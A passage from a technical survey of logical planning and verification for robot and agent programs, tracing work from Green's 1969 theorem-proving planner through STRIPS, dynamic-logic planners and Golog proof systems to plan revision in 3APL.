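Green (1969), in *Application of Theorem Proving to Problem Solving*, described a robot's world in logical axioms. Every fact that can change mentions the state in which it holds, and every action is a function that turns one state into the next. His first example has three axioms:

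1. In state s₁, the object is at b.
2. For every state s, if the object is at b in s, then it is at c in the state push(b, c, s).
3. For every state s, if the object is at c in s, then it is at d in the state push(c, d, s).

Axioms 2 and 3 are contracts. To find a way of getting the object to d, Green used his theorem prover, QA3, to prove that there is a state in which the object is at d. QA3 assumed that no such state exists and looked for a contradiction, recording what the unknown state had to be. By axiom 3, the state could be push(c, d, s), provided the object is at c in s. By axiom 2, s could be the result of pushing the object from b to c, and by axiom 1, the object starts at b in s₁. The recorded answer was push(c, d, push(b, c, s₁)). Read from the inside out, this is a plan to push the object from b to c and then from c to d. The proof that produced the plan also shows that it works.

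Green also handled actions with uncertain results. In one example, action i takes the robot from a to either b or c, and the axioms don't specify which. From b, action j leads to the goal, and from c, action k does. QA3 could prove that the robot can reach the goal, but its answer was "i then j, or i then k", which doesn't tell the robot whether to do j or k. Green added axioms for a conditional operation and for a test of the robot's location. The answer then became "do i; if at b, do j, otherwise do k".

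Green also applied the method to ordinary programs and noticed that he could use one formula for four different tasks. Let R(x, y) mean that y is a sorted version of the list x. Given both lists, the prover checks whether y is correct, and given only x, it sorts the list. If we supply a program, it can try to prove that R holds between every input and the program's output. If we supply none of these, it has to construct a sorting program. For programs that loop or call themselves, the last two tasks need an axiom of mathematical induction. QA3 constructed a program without loops that sorts a pair of numbers.

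### The frame problem

Axiom 2 mentions only the object that the robot pushes. If a second box is at e in state s₁, the axioms don't determine where it is after the push, so it could stay at e or even disappear. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. A description of what an action changes does not imply that everything else stays the same. Green encountered the problem when his robot had to ask somebody for directions, and he had to add an axiom to establish that asking for a path leaves the robot where it is.

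Someone has to write these frame axioms. With 20 actions and 50 kinds of fact, there are 1,000 combinations to consider, and in most of them nothing changes. A general axiom can cover many objects, as Green's frame axiom for pushing covers every object except the one pushed. But the prover still has to apply such an axiom after every action, for every fact the rest of the plan depends on. Raphael (1970), in *Robot Problem Solving Without State Variables*, named this as a major disadvantage of Green's approach, along with its sensitivity to how the user encodes a problem in logic.

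Green himself had seen how much the result depended on the way the axioms were written. Several people had written axioms for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between three pegs, and many of their versions led to no solution. With a better version, QA3 solved the three-disc puzzle easily, generating 98 logical clauses and keeping 25. Green warned that four discs could be much harder.

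A frame axiom can also be false. Green pointed out that an object the robot is pushing might strike another object and move it too. His remedy was for the robot to compare its sensor readings with the condition predicted by the proof for each step of the plan. If they disagree, the robot can make a new plan from the actual state.

### A STRIPS operator as a contract

In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson of SRI replaced frame axioms in their planner STRIPS with the convention that an action changes only the facts it is listed as adding or deleting. STRIPS-style planners typically describe a state as a set of simple facts. Each action, or operator, has a precondition, a list of facts to add and a list of facts to delete.

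The standard examples come from the blocks world, a table with blocks that a robot can stack. A block is clear if nothing is on it. The operator unstack(x, y) takes block x off block y and puts it on the table:

| Part of the operator | For unstack(x, y) | Role in the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | x is on y; x is clear | Must hold before |
| Add list | x is on the table; y is clear | Will hold afterwards |
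| Delete list | x is on y | Will be false afterwards |
| Everything else | Not written down | Frame condition: stays as it was |

When the robot moves a white block, the planner copies the old description and makes three changes, so it no longer has to prove that the block is still white.

The add and delete lists also make it easy to work backwards. A fact holds after an operator exactly when it is on the add list, or it held before and is not on the delete list. So the weakest precondition of "b is clear" for unstack(a, b) is the operator's own precondition, "a is on b and a is clear". For "c is white", it is that precondition together with "c is white".

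Fikes, Hart and Nilsson later extended the system to generalise a finished plan and save it as a "macro action" for use as a single step in a new plan. A companion program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried out the plan.

### Rosenschein's planner in dynamic logic

Add and delete lists can't describe every action. Consider a switch that turns a light on if it is off, and off if it is on. Whether "the light is on" belongs on the add list or the delete list depends on the state. Rosenschein (1982), in *Research on Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, used this example to argue for planning in propositional dynamic logic, an approach he had first presented in 1981. There an action can have several contracts, and the switch has two:

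- If the light is on, then [toggle](the light is off).
- If the light is off, then [toggle](the light is on).

A planning problem in Rosenschein's system has three parts. The vocabulary lists the basic facts and actions. The domain constraints describe the world, including the contracts of the actions. The plan constraints are contracts for an action u that doesn't exist yet, and a solution is a plan that provably satisfies them all when substituted for u. Rosenschein assumes that every basic action terminates, and his plans have no loops, so a solution is totally correct.

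Because the logic is decidable, a computer could in theory try every possible plan and test whether it meets the constraints. Rosenschein dismissed this as "grossly inefficient" and restricted the contracts to formulas in which no operator appears inside a precondition or postcondition. With a sufficiently complete set of constraints, each step of the search then needs only ordinary propositional reasoning.

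Regression carries a goal backwards through an action. Suppose the light must be on after toggle. Only the second contract guarantees this, so the regressed condition is "the light is off". This is the weakest precondition, because in every other state the light is on and toggle turns it off. Regressing again gives "the light is on" as the condition for two toggles, which agrees with Dijkstra's rule for sequences.

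A larger example in Rosenschein's paper uses letters for the facts. Let the action be putting a box on a conveyor belt, with these contracts:

- If the belt is running, the box will be in bay 1 or bay 2.
- If the gate to bay 1 is shut, the box will not be in bay 1.
- If the box is urgent and a clerk is on duty, the clerk will have a message about it.

The goal is that the box is in bay 2 or the clerk has a message. To regress it, we look for sets of postconditions that together imply it. The first two contracts have the postconditions "bay 1 or bay 2" and "not bay 1", which together imply "bay 2", so these contracts are enough if both their preconditions hold. The third contract is enough on its own if its precondition holds. The regressed goal is therefore "the belt is running and the gate is shut, or the box is urgent and a clerk is on duty".

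This is the weakest condition that we can prove sufficient, but a weaker one may also be sufficient. If the belt sends every heavy box to bay 2 but no contract includes this fact, the robot could also achieve the goal with a heavy box while the gate is open. Dijkstra avoided this gap because the meaning of an assignment is completely fixed, whereas a contract for an action may describe only part of what the action does. Rosenschein pointed out that his planner loses no solutions to this gap, since it searches only for plans that it can prove correct.

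Progression works forwards from what we know before an action to what must be true after it. For example, if the belt is running and the gate is shut, the box will be in bay 2. Frame conditions, which state what an action leaves unchanged, must also be written as contracts.

His search method, which he called "bigression", works from both ends. Given a starting condition p and a goal q, it checks whether p implies q. If so, the plan is complete. If not, the planner can do any of the following and then check again:

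- progress p through an action and add that action to the end of the plan's opening part;
- regress q through an action and add that action to the start of the plan's closing part;
- choose a fact t that p leaves open, solve the problem once with t and once with not-t, and join the two plans with a test.

Suppose the light must be on at the end and we know nothing about it at the start. Reasoning forward through a toggle (progression) establishes only that the light is on or off. Reasoning backward from the goal (regression) gives the condition that the light is off before the toggle, which we don't know to be true, and regressing through a second toggle brings back the original goal. The planner skips steps that lead to no new condition, so it tries a test, which produces the plan "if the light is on, do nothing; otherwise toggle". The two branches can rejoin before further actions. In an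 earlier planner by David Warren they could not, so any actions they had in common had to appear in both.

The planner keeps a formula for every point in the plan, much like the symbolic states of the previous section. Rosenschein handled goals such as "never let the battery run flat" by rejecting any path whose formula implies a violation. This check does not guarantee that the goal is met, because a formula that does not constrain the battery level implies neither that the battery is flat nor that it isn't.

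The method extends to hierarchical planning because the system describes a basic action and an unknown plan in the same way. "Fetch a box" can be a single action with its own contracts in a high-level plan. One level down, those contracts become the plan constraints for a new problem, whose solution might be "drive to the shelf; lift; drive back". If every action in the high-level plan has such a solution, the whole plan is correct, and nobody has to check the combined low-level steps for unexpected interactions.

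Rosenschein contrasted this with NOAH, Earl Sacerdoti's planner from the mid-1970s. NOAH postponed decisions about the order of actions, partly because an order that looked right at one level could turn out to be wrong at the next. Rosenschein objected that this can happen only if the low-level plan does not do exactly what the high-level action was specified to do, and in that case the hierarchy no longer divides the problem into independent parts. Postponing the order also makes it harder to work out what is true after the actions are done. A planner may have to consider 252 ways of interleaving two unordered branches of five actions each. NOAH's efficiency therefore depended on conflicts being easy to detect in practice.

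Rosenschein called his paper a foundational study. Its method has no loops. It also has no variables that range over objects, so a warehouse with 100 boxes would need separate facts and contracts for each box. He thought a practical system would need at least general patterns for such axioms.

### Clearing a block under a tower

A plan without loops can't clear a block under a tower of unknown height, because ten unstacking actions, for example, can't remove eleven blocks. Green had suggested that his method, given an induction axiom, would yield a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs, but he had not tried this on QA3.

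Manna and Waldinger's *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis* (1980) developed a method for constructing recursive programs by theorem proving, including mathematical induction. Their *How to Clear a Block* (1986) adapted this kind of reasoning to plans. In its "plan theory", formulas can refer to plans as objects, and the frame axioms are part of the prover's basic inference rule. They reported that inductive proofs for even the simplest planning problems, such as clearing a block, required "challenging generalizations".

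If each block can hold at most one other and the table always has room, a short plan can clear a block x. If x is already clear, the plan does nothing. Otherwise, it clears y, the block on x, by the same plan and then puts y on the table.

The obvious induction fails to prove that for every block x there is a plan that clears it. The induction is on the number of blocks above x, so we may assume there is a plan that clears y, the block directly on x, because y has one fewer block above it. The robot can follow that plan and then put y on the table, but x may still not be clear. Suppose z is on y and y is on x. One plan that clears y is to put z on the table, put y on the table, and then put z on x. Block y is now clear, but z is on x, and moving y doesn't change that.

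The proof works if we make the stronger claim that, for every block, there is a plan that clears it and leaves both it and every block below it where they were.

1. If nothing is on x, the empty plan satisfies the claim.
2. Otherwise y is on x. By the induction hypothesis, a plan clears y and leaves y and every block below it in place. Therefore y is clear and still on x.
3. The robot puts y on the table. Now x is clear, and neither x nor any block below it has moved.

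The stronger claim is easier to prove because each step of the induction can assume that claim for a shorter tower. The part we added is a frame condition, which serves the same purpose as the extra battery condition in the invariant for the robot that could only carry. The plan terminates because every recursive call concerns a block with fewer blocks above it.

### "Plans are Programs"

Rosenschein and Henry Kautz, who used dynamic logic for planning in 1982, described basic actions with axioms that the domain designer could choose freely, so the axioms could contradict each other. In *A New Logical Framework for Deductive Planning* (1992), Stephan and Biundo of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence wanted to rule this out. They followed what they called the "Plans are Programs" paradigm and wrote the basic actions as programs too.

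One way to treat a plan as a program is to treat relations such as "on" and "clear" as data, which the program can change as it would change a number. A state consists of a finite table for each relation, and two elementary operations add a row to a table or delete one. A finite series of these operations can turn any state into any other. Unstack becomes a small program. If x is on y and x is clear, it adds x to the blocks on the table, adds y to the clear blocks and deletes "x on y". Otherwise, it aborts.

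The elementary operations have exact weakest preconditions, just as assignments do. After the program adds "a on b", the formula "x is on y" is true if it was true before, or if x is a and y is b. After it deletes "a on b", the formula is true if it was true before and either x is not a or y is not b. To regress a goal through an operation, we replace each mention of the relation with the corresponding condition on the earlier state. We can then prove the contract for unstack as a theorem about its program.

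General facts about the domain also become theorems, such as the fact that a block is clear exactly when no block is on it. Stephan and Biundo treat this as an invariant, to be included in the description of the starting state and proved to be preserved by every basic action. For unstack, the proof also requires that no two blocks rest on the same block, which they mention elsewhere as a possible constraint. If two blocks could rest on a block y, unstacking one would mark y as clear while the other was still on it.

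They address the frame problem by reading the program. Unstack changes only the tables for "table", "clear" and "on", so a white block stays white. An algorithm lists every addition and deletion that a plan could make. A true statement stays true if it matches none of the deletions, and a false one stays false if it matches none of the additions. The algorithm also works for recursive plans, and the verification system KIV can automatically generate a formal proof of each result. They therefore keep the convenience of STRIPS without having to assume that its convention holds.

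Some plans need to pick an object while they run. For example, to empty a box, the robot repeatedly chooses a block in it and moves the block to another box. The language's "choose" construct can select any object, and a plan can abort if the choice is unsuitable. Even with a proof of a diamond formula about such a plan, the executor must therefore still make the right choices. Choices also make the frame algorithm less precise. If the program deletes a fact about a chosen block, the algorithm must assume that the chosen block could be any block, and someone has to prove the remaining frame conditions separately.

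### Why planners turned to searching states

Deductive planners could express tests, recursion and incomplete knowledge, and they produced a proof along with the plan. Even so, planners that search through states for a sequence of actions replaced them. De Giacomo and Lenzerini noted in *Enhanced Propositional Dynamic Logic for Reasoning about Concurrent Actions* that researchers had made little use of dynamic logic for reasoning about actions, and named Rosenschein and Kautz among the main exceptions.

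Each step takes less computation in a STRIPS-style planner than in a deductive one. In a fully described state, a STRIPS-style planner tests a precondition by looking up a few facts and finds the next state by changing a few more. A deductive planner has to prove that one formula implies another. In De Giacomo and Lenzerini's logic, a single inference can establish that some sequence of actions reaches a goal, but in the worst case this takes exponential time, as it does in propositional dynamic logic itself. The number of possibilities also grows exponentially when searching states. If ten actions are possible at every step, there are ten billion sequences of ten actions. But each sequence is quick to examine because the state descriptions are simple.

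Deductive planning also required more work from its users, who had to find an encoding that the prover could handle. For recursive plans, a person or a program also had to find the stronger claim that makes the induction work. In 1992 Stephan and Biundo still listed the automatic generation of recursive plans as future work.

Many planning problems don't need that generality. If the robot knows that five blocks are stacked on x, a search can find the five moves that clear it without any induction. Those moves are correct for that tower, but the planner has to search again if there are six blocks.

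## Proof rules for robot programs in Golog, 1997 to 2016

In 1997 Hector Levesque, Raymond Reiter and three colleagues published Golog, a language in which a programmer outlines a robot's behaviour and leaves some choices open, such as which block to move next. This puts Golog between a planner, which searches for every action, and an ordinary program, which fixes every action in advance. Golog's interpreter reasons about the effects of actions to find choices that let the program run to its end, so it searches only the action sequences that the outline permits. The name stands for "alGOl in LOGic", because the language's sequences, tests, loops and procedures come from the programming language Algol.

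A simple Golog program is "while at least two blocks are on the table, choose blocks u and v and move u onto v". Golog has the same tests, sequences, free choices and iteration as Pratt's dynamic logic, and builds "if" and "while" from them in the same way. It also has procedures, which can call themselves, and an operator π that chooses an object. The instruction (π u, v) move(u, v) moves one block onto another, and the interpreter picks both blocks.

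### The axioms behind a Golog program

Golog describes actions in the situation calculus, a logic that McCarthy and Hayes set out in 1969. A situation is a history: the initial situation and the actions performed since. Two different histories can therefore lead to the same state. The designer of a domain writes three kinds of axiom, which for the blocks world look like this:

- A precondition axiom for each action. The robot can perform move(x, y) exactly when x and y are clear and are different blocks.
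- A successor state axiom for each kind of fact that can change. After any action, x is on the table exactly when the action moved x to the table, or x was already there and the action did not move it onto another block.
- Axioms about the initial situation.

The words "exactly when" in the successor state axiom solve the frame problem. Moving u onto v can take only u off the table, so every other block on the table stays there. In a domain with 20 actions and 50 kinds of fact, the designer writes 50 of these axioms instead of considering 1,000 combinations of action and fact.

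The interpreter uses these axioms to control the robot, and proofs can use them too. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) describes this as an advantage of Golog, since nobody has to build a separate model of the program before verifying it.

### Liu's triples and rules

The situation calculus can express the meaning of a Golog program as one formula, so in theory a theorem prover could work on it directly. Liu (2002), in *A Hoare-Style Proof System for Robot Programs*, considered this infeasible because even a simple program can expand into a very complicated formula. She instead adapted Hoare's rules so that a proof follows the program's text.

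Her triple {Q} δ {R} expresses partial correctness for every situation s that the robot can reach by actions whose preconditions hold. If Q holds in s, and the program δ can lead from s to a situation s′, then R holds in s′.

Hoare's basic step was assignment, which has the same effect in every program. Golog's basic steps are actions that the designer defines, so Liu takes their effects from the successor state axioms. For example, the axiom for "on the table" gives {x is on the table and u is not x} move(u, v) {x is on the table}.

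Another of her rules lets a proof assume that an action's precondition holds. The strict rule for carry in the battery example required a proof of the precondition, which ruled out the empty claim about a robot with a flat battery. Liu's lenient rule allows such claims, but it suits Golog's open choices. Most choices of u and v in the program above are impossible because one of the blocks has something on it, and the interpreter skips them. A strict rule would reject the program because of these choices, even though the robot never carries them out. Under the lenient rule, however, a triple does not guarantee that any choice will work.

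The rules for combining programs follow the structure of the text:

- To prove a triple for δ₁ | δ₂, a free choice, prove it for δ₁ and for δ₂.
- To prove it for (π x) δ(x), prove it for δ(x) without assuming anything about x. The precondition and postcondition must not mention x.
- From {Q} δ {Q}, infer {Q} δ∗ {Q}, where δ∗ repeats δ any number of times.
- To prove a triple for a recursive procedure, assume it for the calls inside the procedure and prove it for the procedure's body.

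### One block left on the table

Liu applies the rules to the program that stacks blocks while at least two are on the table. She proves that if at least one block is on the table at the start, exactly one is on the table when the program ends. Her nine-line proof, put into words, is as follows.

1. Let x and y be two different blocks on the table, and let the robot move u onto v. If u is not x, then x is still on the table afterwards.
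2. If u is x, then u is not y, so y is still on the table.
3. In either case, x or y is on the table after the move.
4. This conclusion does not mention u or v, so it holds whichever blocks the interpreter chooses.
5. It also holds for any x and y. So if two different blocks are on the table before a pass, at least one is on the table after it.
6. "Some block is on the table" is therefore a loop invariant. When the loop ends, there are no longer two different blocks on the table, so there is exactly one.

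The proof doesn't show that the program ends. Suppose a and b are on the table and c is on a. The program lets the robot move c onto b, then back onto a, and so on forever. If the programmer restricts u to blocks on the table, each pass leaves one fewer block there, so the number of blocks on the table is a variant.

Liu's other example is a recursive procedure that takes a tower apart. If the top block b is on the table, the procedure stops. Otherwise it moves b to the table and calls itself on c, the block that was under b. Liu wants to prove that b and every block below it end up on the table. Assuming this for the call on c tells us that c and the blocks below it end up on the table, but it doesn't rule out that the call moves b again. Liu therefore proves a stronger statement, which says that any block already on the table when the call begins also ends up on the table. Manna and Waldinger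 had to strengthen their claim about clearing a block for a similar reason.

Liu proved that the rules are sound, meaning that everything they prove follows from the domain's axioms. For programs without procedures, she also proved the converse, relative completeness, under two assumptions. The first, as in Cook's result, is that an oracle supplies the general facts about the domain that a proof needs. The second is that the language can express, for every program and postcondition R, the weakest condition under which all terminating runs end with R true.

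The blocks world does not meet the second proviso. A program without procedures can build a tower of even height and leave at most one block over. One block is then on the table if the total number of blocks is even, and two if it is odd. The condition we need is "the number of blocks is even", but no formula that mentions only blocks and their positions can express it. Liu conjectured that adding arithmetic would be enough for domains in which each action changes finitely many facts. She left completeness for procedures open.

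### Extended regression

Liu's rules leave it to a person to find the proof, including the invariants. In 2015 Li and Liu, in *Automatic Verification of Partial Correctness of Golog Programs*, automated the search with what they call extended regression. It carries the postcondition backwards through the whole program, much as Dijkstra's calculation does:

- For an action, the regressed condition is "if the action is possible, the postcondition will hold after it".
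- For a free choice, it must hold for both alternatives, and for π it must hold for every object.
- For a loop with condition C and postcondition Q, it is an invariant I with two properties. One pass preserves I, and I implies "Q or C", so Q holds when the loop stops.

The triple is true if the program's precondition implies the final regressed condition. This implication is in first-order logic and does not mention the program, so a standard theorem prover can work on it.

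To find I, the system starts with the weakest candidate, "Q or C". For plan B and the postcondition n = 0, this candidate is "n = 0 or n > 0", which means n ≥ 0. Every pass of plan B preserves it, so the search ends immediately. Li and Liu call such cases trivial, and 11 of the 22 triples in their experiments were trivial.

A less trivial program collects all the green blocks. In its first loop, the robot takes the towers apart, collecting each green block and putting the others on the table. In the second, while there is a green block on the table, it chooses a block and collects it if it is green. For the second loop, "Q or C" is "every green block is collected, or some green block is on the table". One pass through the loop can make this false if one green block is on the table and another is still in a tower. The robot may collect the one on the table, leaving a green block uncollected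 but none on the table.

The system now has to strengthen the candidate, for which it has three heuristics. It can drop alternatives from an "or" statement, merge a claim about some object with a claim about every object, or replace variables with constants that occur in the triple and vice versa. Li and Liu apply these heuristics to the part of the regressed condition that the prover could not establish, but the effect is easiest to see on the first candidate. Merging "some green block is on the table" with "every green block is collected" gives "every green block is on the table or collected", which is the invariant the system found.

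Candidates can also be too strong. "Every green block is on the table" implies the candidate above, but it becomes false once the robot collects a green block. Li and Liu filter out such candidates with small models, which are concrete states with only a few objects. The user supplies some starting states. The system runs the program on them for up to a fixed number of passes and records the states at the start of each loop. An invariant must be true in all the recorded states. If a run ends in a state that violates the postcondition, that run is a counterexample, and the system reports that the triple is false. If the system finds neither a proof nor a counterexample within its limits, it gives no verdict.

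The system verified all 22 triples, which came from nine domains, on a laptop. The green blocks took longest, at 46 seconds. A program with nested loops, in which a two-handed robot fetches objects from another room, took 32 seconds. These times exclude the earlier search for state constraints, which are general facts, such as "a collected block is not on the table", that the system used in the proofs. The system found 17 constraints in 103 seconds in the green blocks domain, but took 19 minutes to find two in a transport domain. Li and Liu also report that it failed on a few programs from other domains, because the programs involved arithmetic or the theorem prover was too slow.

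### Predicate abstraction

A year later, Mo, Li and Liu addressed arithmetic in *Automatic Verification of Golog Programs via Predicate Abstraction*. They replaced the three heuristics with one method that builds candidates from the finite set of predicates in the precondition, the postcondition, the tests in the loop and the formula to be strengthened. The method combines these predicates into clauses, shortest first, and tries different quantifiers and numerical bounds. A candidate must be true in the small models and imply the formula to be strengthened, which an SMT solver checks.

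In one test program, a robot moves along a row of cells from right to left and has to visit them all. The variable xpos holds the number of cells still to visit. The system found the invariant "every cell from xpos + 1 to the end of the row has been visited" in one second. Before this search, the system looks for simple equations and inequalities between the program's variables. It fits them to the small models and then tests whether a pass through the loop preserves them.

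The new method verified five of six arithmetic programs. Three took no more than two seconds each, a sorting program took nearly four minutes, and a search through an array took more than seven minutes. It did not verify the sixth, which visits every cell of a square grid, because the proof needs two new clauses at once and the system adds them one at a time. Mo and colleagues write that searching for combinations of clauses would lead to a combinatorial explosion.

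Some of these proofs establish less than the names of the programs suggest. One program computes A × B by repeatedly adding 1 in nested loops. The published invariant makes the total five times the number of outer passes, so the proof can only cover the case where B is 5. The sorting program compares neighbouring elements. If the left one is smaller, it moves on. Otherwise, it swaps the two and starts again from the beginning. On an array with a repeated number, it eventually keeps swapping two equal neighbours forever. The triple is still true because it only covers runs that finish.

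The new method is more general but much slower on the old problems. The table gives the slowest proof in each domain that both papers list, except for three domains in which every triple was trivial for the new method. The papers used different machines, but the difference is too small to explain the gap.

| Domain | 2015 method (seconds) | 2016 method (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 3 | 514 |
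| Green blocks | 46 | 1,388 |
| Gripper | 6 | 2,138 |
| Logistics | 7 | 23 |
| Recycling | 18 | 964 |

Mo and colleagues write that the new method proves every triple from the 2015 paper, although their results list only 18 of the 22.

### A winning strategy that gets stuck

Mo and colleagues also verified strategies for games, where the lenient treatment of preconditions became a practical problem. In one game, players A and B take turns to remove one, two or three stones, and whoever takes the last stone loses. A can win by always leaving a number of stones that has remainder 1 when divided by 4. A therefore takes three stones when the remainder before the move is 0, one when it is 2 and two when it is 3.

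The Golog program for the game is a loop in which A follows the strategy and B then makes any legal move. The postcondition requires that it be A's turn when no stones are left, which means that B took the last one. The system proved this triple in 13 seconds. But each pass ends with a move by B, so every completed run ends with A's turn, whatever strategy A follows. If A takes the last stone, B has no legal move, so the run gets stuck and the triple doesn't cover it.

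Suppose A wrongly takes two stones when the remainder is 0. From four stones, A leaves two, B takes one, and A faces a single stone, a case the strategy doesn't cover. To rule this out, Mo and colleagues proved another triple, that after any number of rounds the remainder is 0, 2 or 3, so A always has a move under the strategy. This proof took three seconds. They used the same method to verify strategies for two versions of Chomp, a game about eating cookies from a grid.

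### Plans for a robot that lacks information

Proving that a robot can carry out its plan is harder when the robot doesn't know the full state. In *Proof System for Plan Verification under 0-Approximation Semantics*, Zhao and Shen (2011) define the triple {X} c {Y} to mean that if the robot knows the facts in X, it can carry out the plan c and will then know the facts in Y. Their plans have tests but no loops, so every plan terminates.

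In their example, a robot has to defuse a bomb, which is safe only when the bomb's alarm is off. A switch toggles the alarm. The robot doesn't know whether the alarm is on, so "defuse" may set off the bomb, and so may "switch, then defuse". The plan that works is "check the alarm; if it is on, press the switch; defuse". Checking changes nothing in the world, but afterwards the robot knows whether the alarm is on. To prove a triple for a plan that starts with such an action, we prove the rest of the plan once for each possible answer. If the alarm is on, the robot turns it off with the switch, and if it is off, the robot leaves it alone. In both cases the robot knows that the alarm is off when it defuses the bomb.

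This proof is impossible without "check" because the rule for tests requires the robot to know which branch applies. Hoare's rule has no such requirement, since it lets the program use the true value of any variable.

Zhao and Shen represent the robot's knowledge as a list of facts it knows to be true and a list of facts it knows to be false. This approximation makes planning easier than tracking every possible state would, but it loses some conclusions. Suppose an action starts a pump if a valve is open, and also if it is shut. The pump will run either way, but a robot that doesn't know the valve's position can't conclude this, because it knows neither condition to be true. The proof system is complete only for the conclusions that the approximation allows.

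The paper suggests that an idle robot could prove short triples and store them. Each set of known facts becomes a point on a map, and each proved plan becomes an arrow between two points, so a longer plan is a path along the arrows. Finding a path is quick if the map contains one. But with 20 facts, each of which may be true, false or unknown, there are about 3.5 billion possible sets of known facts, so a robot could store only a small part of the map.

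He and Zhao (2016), in *Reasoning about actions with loops via Hoare logic*, extended the approach to loops and to actions with uncertain outcomes. They proved their rules sound and relatively complete, and kept the idea of storing short proofs for later use.

### Golog verification from 2020 on

Much of the recent work on Golog uses temporal formulas, which describe what happens during a run, instead of triples. Researchers reduce the program to an abstract system on which an algorithm can check the formula. *A Hoare Logic for Domain Specification (Full Version)* (2024) contrasts this approach with its own deductive rules, which are for conventional programming languages.

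No algorithm can do this for all Golog programs, so researchers have looked for restrictions under which one exists. *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (Hofmann and Claßen, 2024) describes a series of such results. Many of them restrict formulas to two variables and counting, and limit the effects actions can have. Two variables and counting are enough to express "Every shelf holds at most two boxes", but not "If x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z", which is one of Liu's axioms for the blocks world.

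Hofmann and Claßen look for the choices that make a program succeed. Liu's triples cover all of a program's finished runs but don't identify the choices that lead to one. Hofmann and Claßen separate the robot's actions from those of its environment, such as customers who can order coffee at any time, and allow any number of environment actions before the robot responds. Their method treats the program as a game on a finite graph and computes a policy that completes the program and meets a temporal goal, whatever the environment does. In experiments, the method handled domains with an unlimited number of objects.

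Other researchers have added noise. In a belief program, actions and sensors can be unreliable, and a test refers to what the robot believes. *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022) studies when verification of such programs is decidable. In 2023 Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *Verifying Belief-Based Programs via Symbolic Dynamic Programming*, noted that a general algorithm to carry it out was still missing and set out to provide one. (The Liu of that paper is Daxin Liu.)

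Yongmei Liu's group has turned to plans that solve a whole class of problems. For example, to clear a block under a tower of any height, we could ignore which blocks are above it and track only how many there are. Each move reduces that number by one. A plan for the simplified problem is certain to work on real towers only if the simplification is sound. *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning* (Cui, Kuang and Liu, 2022) presents a way to check this automatically.

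## Agents that choose, nest and revise their plans, 1999 to 2016

A Golog interpreter carries out one program, in which the author has marked the choices the interpreter may make. An agent in the language 3APL, which Koen Hindriks and colleagues presented in 1999, instead has a library of plans. It stores beliefs, which are facts it takes to be true, and goals, which are facts it has to bring about. Rules in the program match plans to beliefs and goals. Several plans may be under way at once, and other rules can rewrite a plan while it is being carried out. The agent can therefore miss its goals even if every plan in the library is correct, so proving a triple for each plan is not enough.

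### Breakfast before work

Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2010), in *Reasoning about agent deliberation*, show this with a small agent in SimpleAPL, a fragment of 3APL without plan revision. The agent is at home, it is raining, and its goals are to have breakfast and to be at work. Its program has two rules:

- If being at work is a goal and the agent is at home, adopt the plan "if it is raining, take the umbrella, otherwise take sunglasses; then walk to work".
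- If breakfast is a goal and the agent is at home, adopt the plan "eat breakfast".

Each action's contract requires the agent to be at home, and walking to work makes that condition false. The paper assumes that beliefs are always correct and actions always succeed, so the agent's beliefs and goals can serve as the state.

The result depends on the agent's execution strategy, which determines when the interpreter adopts plans and in what order it carries out their steps. The paper compares four strategies:

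- **Non-interleaved.** Adopt a plan and finish it before adopting another.
- **Fully interleaved.** At any point, either adopt a plan or carry out the next step of any current plan.
- **Alternating, one plan.** Adopt a plan, carry out one step of one current plan, and repeat.
- **Alternating, all plans.** Adopt a plan, carry out one step of every current plan, and repeat.

To verify the agent, we translate its program into dynamic logic. Tests, choices and loops inside a plan translate much as they do for ordinary programs. Each plan also starts with an "adopt" action and finishes with an "end" action, so the breakfast rule becomes "adopt; eat; end". The translated program can run any selection of these blocks, each one or more times, with their steps interleaved in any order.

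This translation is the same for every strategy. To check a program under a different strategy, we change only the axioms that describe the strategy. These axioms use flags, extra facts that record how far each plan has got. Under the fully interleaved strategy, the agent can adopt a plan if the rule's conditions hold and that plan's "started" flag is false. Under the non-interleaved strategy, the "started" flags of all plans must be false, so two plans never overlap. The alternating strategies need another flag to record that a plan has taken its step. Alechina, Dastani and colleagues (2008) had already given such axioms for the non-interleaved and fully interleaved strategies in *Reasoning about agent execution strategies*.

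As an example, the paper proves that the agent always achieves both goals if it alternates between adopting a plan and taking one step of every plan. Suppose it adopts the work plan first. The test for rain takes one step, and then the agent must adopt the breakfast plan. In the next round, it takes the umbrella and eats, in either order, before it walks to work. Under each of the other three strategies, the agent can leave home before eating.

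Removing the test from the work plan would break this guarantee. If the plan were "take the umbrella; walk to work", walking and eating would fall in the same round, and the agent might walk to work before eating.

The published formula is also slightly too strong. The translation includes a run in which the agent adopts only the breakfast plan, eats, and finishes the plan still at home. A box formula is true only if its postcondition holds after every run, and "breakfast and at work" does not hold after this one. The formula would be correct if it covered only runs that continue until no rule applies.

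A computer can check such formulas, but Alechina and colleagues put the worst-case running time at triple exponential in the size of the program. Writing out the frame conditions can take exponentially many axioms, and checking a property against those axioms can take time doubly exponential in their total size.

### When the second step changes the first

In full 3APL, a plan revision rule replaces the beginning of the current plan with another plan. Suppose "deliver" is an abstract step, which the robot can't carry out until a rule replaces it, and the program has these two rules:

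- "Deliver" may become "carry".
- "Deliver; charge" may become "charge".

The second rule might be meant to let a robot put off its delivery if it is about to charge anyway. Suppose the robot starts with one box and a battery level of 50.

If the whole plan is "deliver", only the first rule matches, and the robot moves the box. Charging afterwards doesn't bring the box back, so [deliver][charge](n = 0) is true. But if the robot starts with the plan "deliver; charge", both rules match. It may apply the second rule and charge without moving the box, so [deliver; charge](n = 0) is false. In ordinary dynamic logic these two formulas are equivalent. Hoare's rule for sequences also fails, since we could prove a triple for each step and combine them into a false triple for the plan.

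Van Riemsdijk, de Boer and Meyer (2005) identified this problem in *Dynamic Logic for Plan Revision in Intelligent Agents*, using an abstract example of the same form. They compare revision rules with procedures, which also replace a name with a body. A procedure call expands the same way whatever comes after it, so we can prove a triple for the call and use it in any sequence. But a revision rule may depend on what comes next, so we can infer little about longer plans that begin with "deliver" from a triple for "deliver" alone.

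Their solution is to count revisions. Write [π]ₙQ for "Q holds after every terminating run of π that uses at most n revisions". If c is the first step and π is the rest of the plan, the main axiom is:

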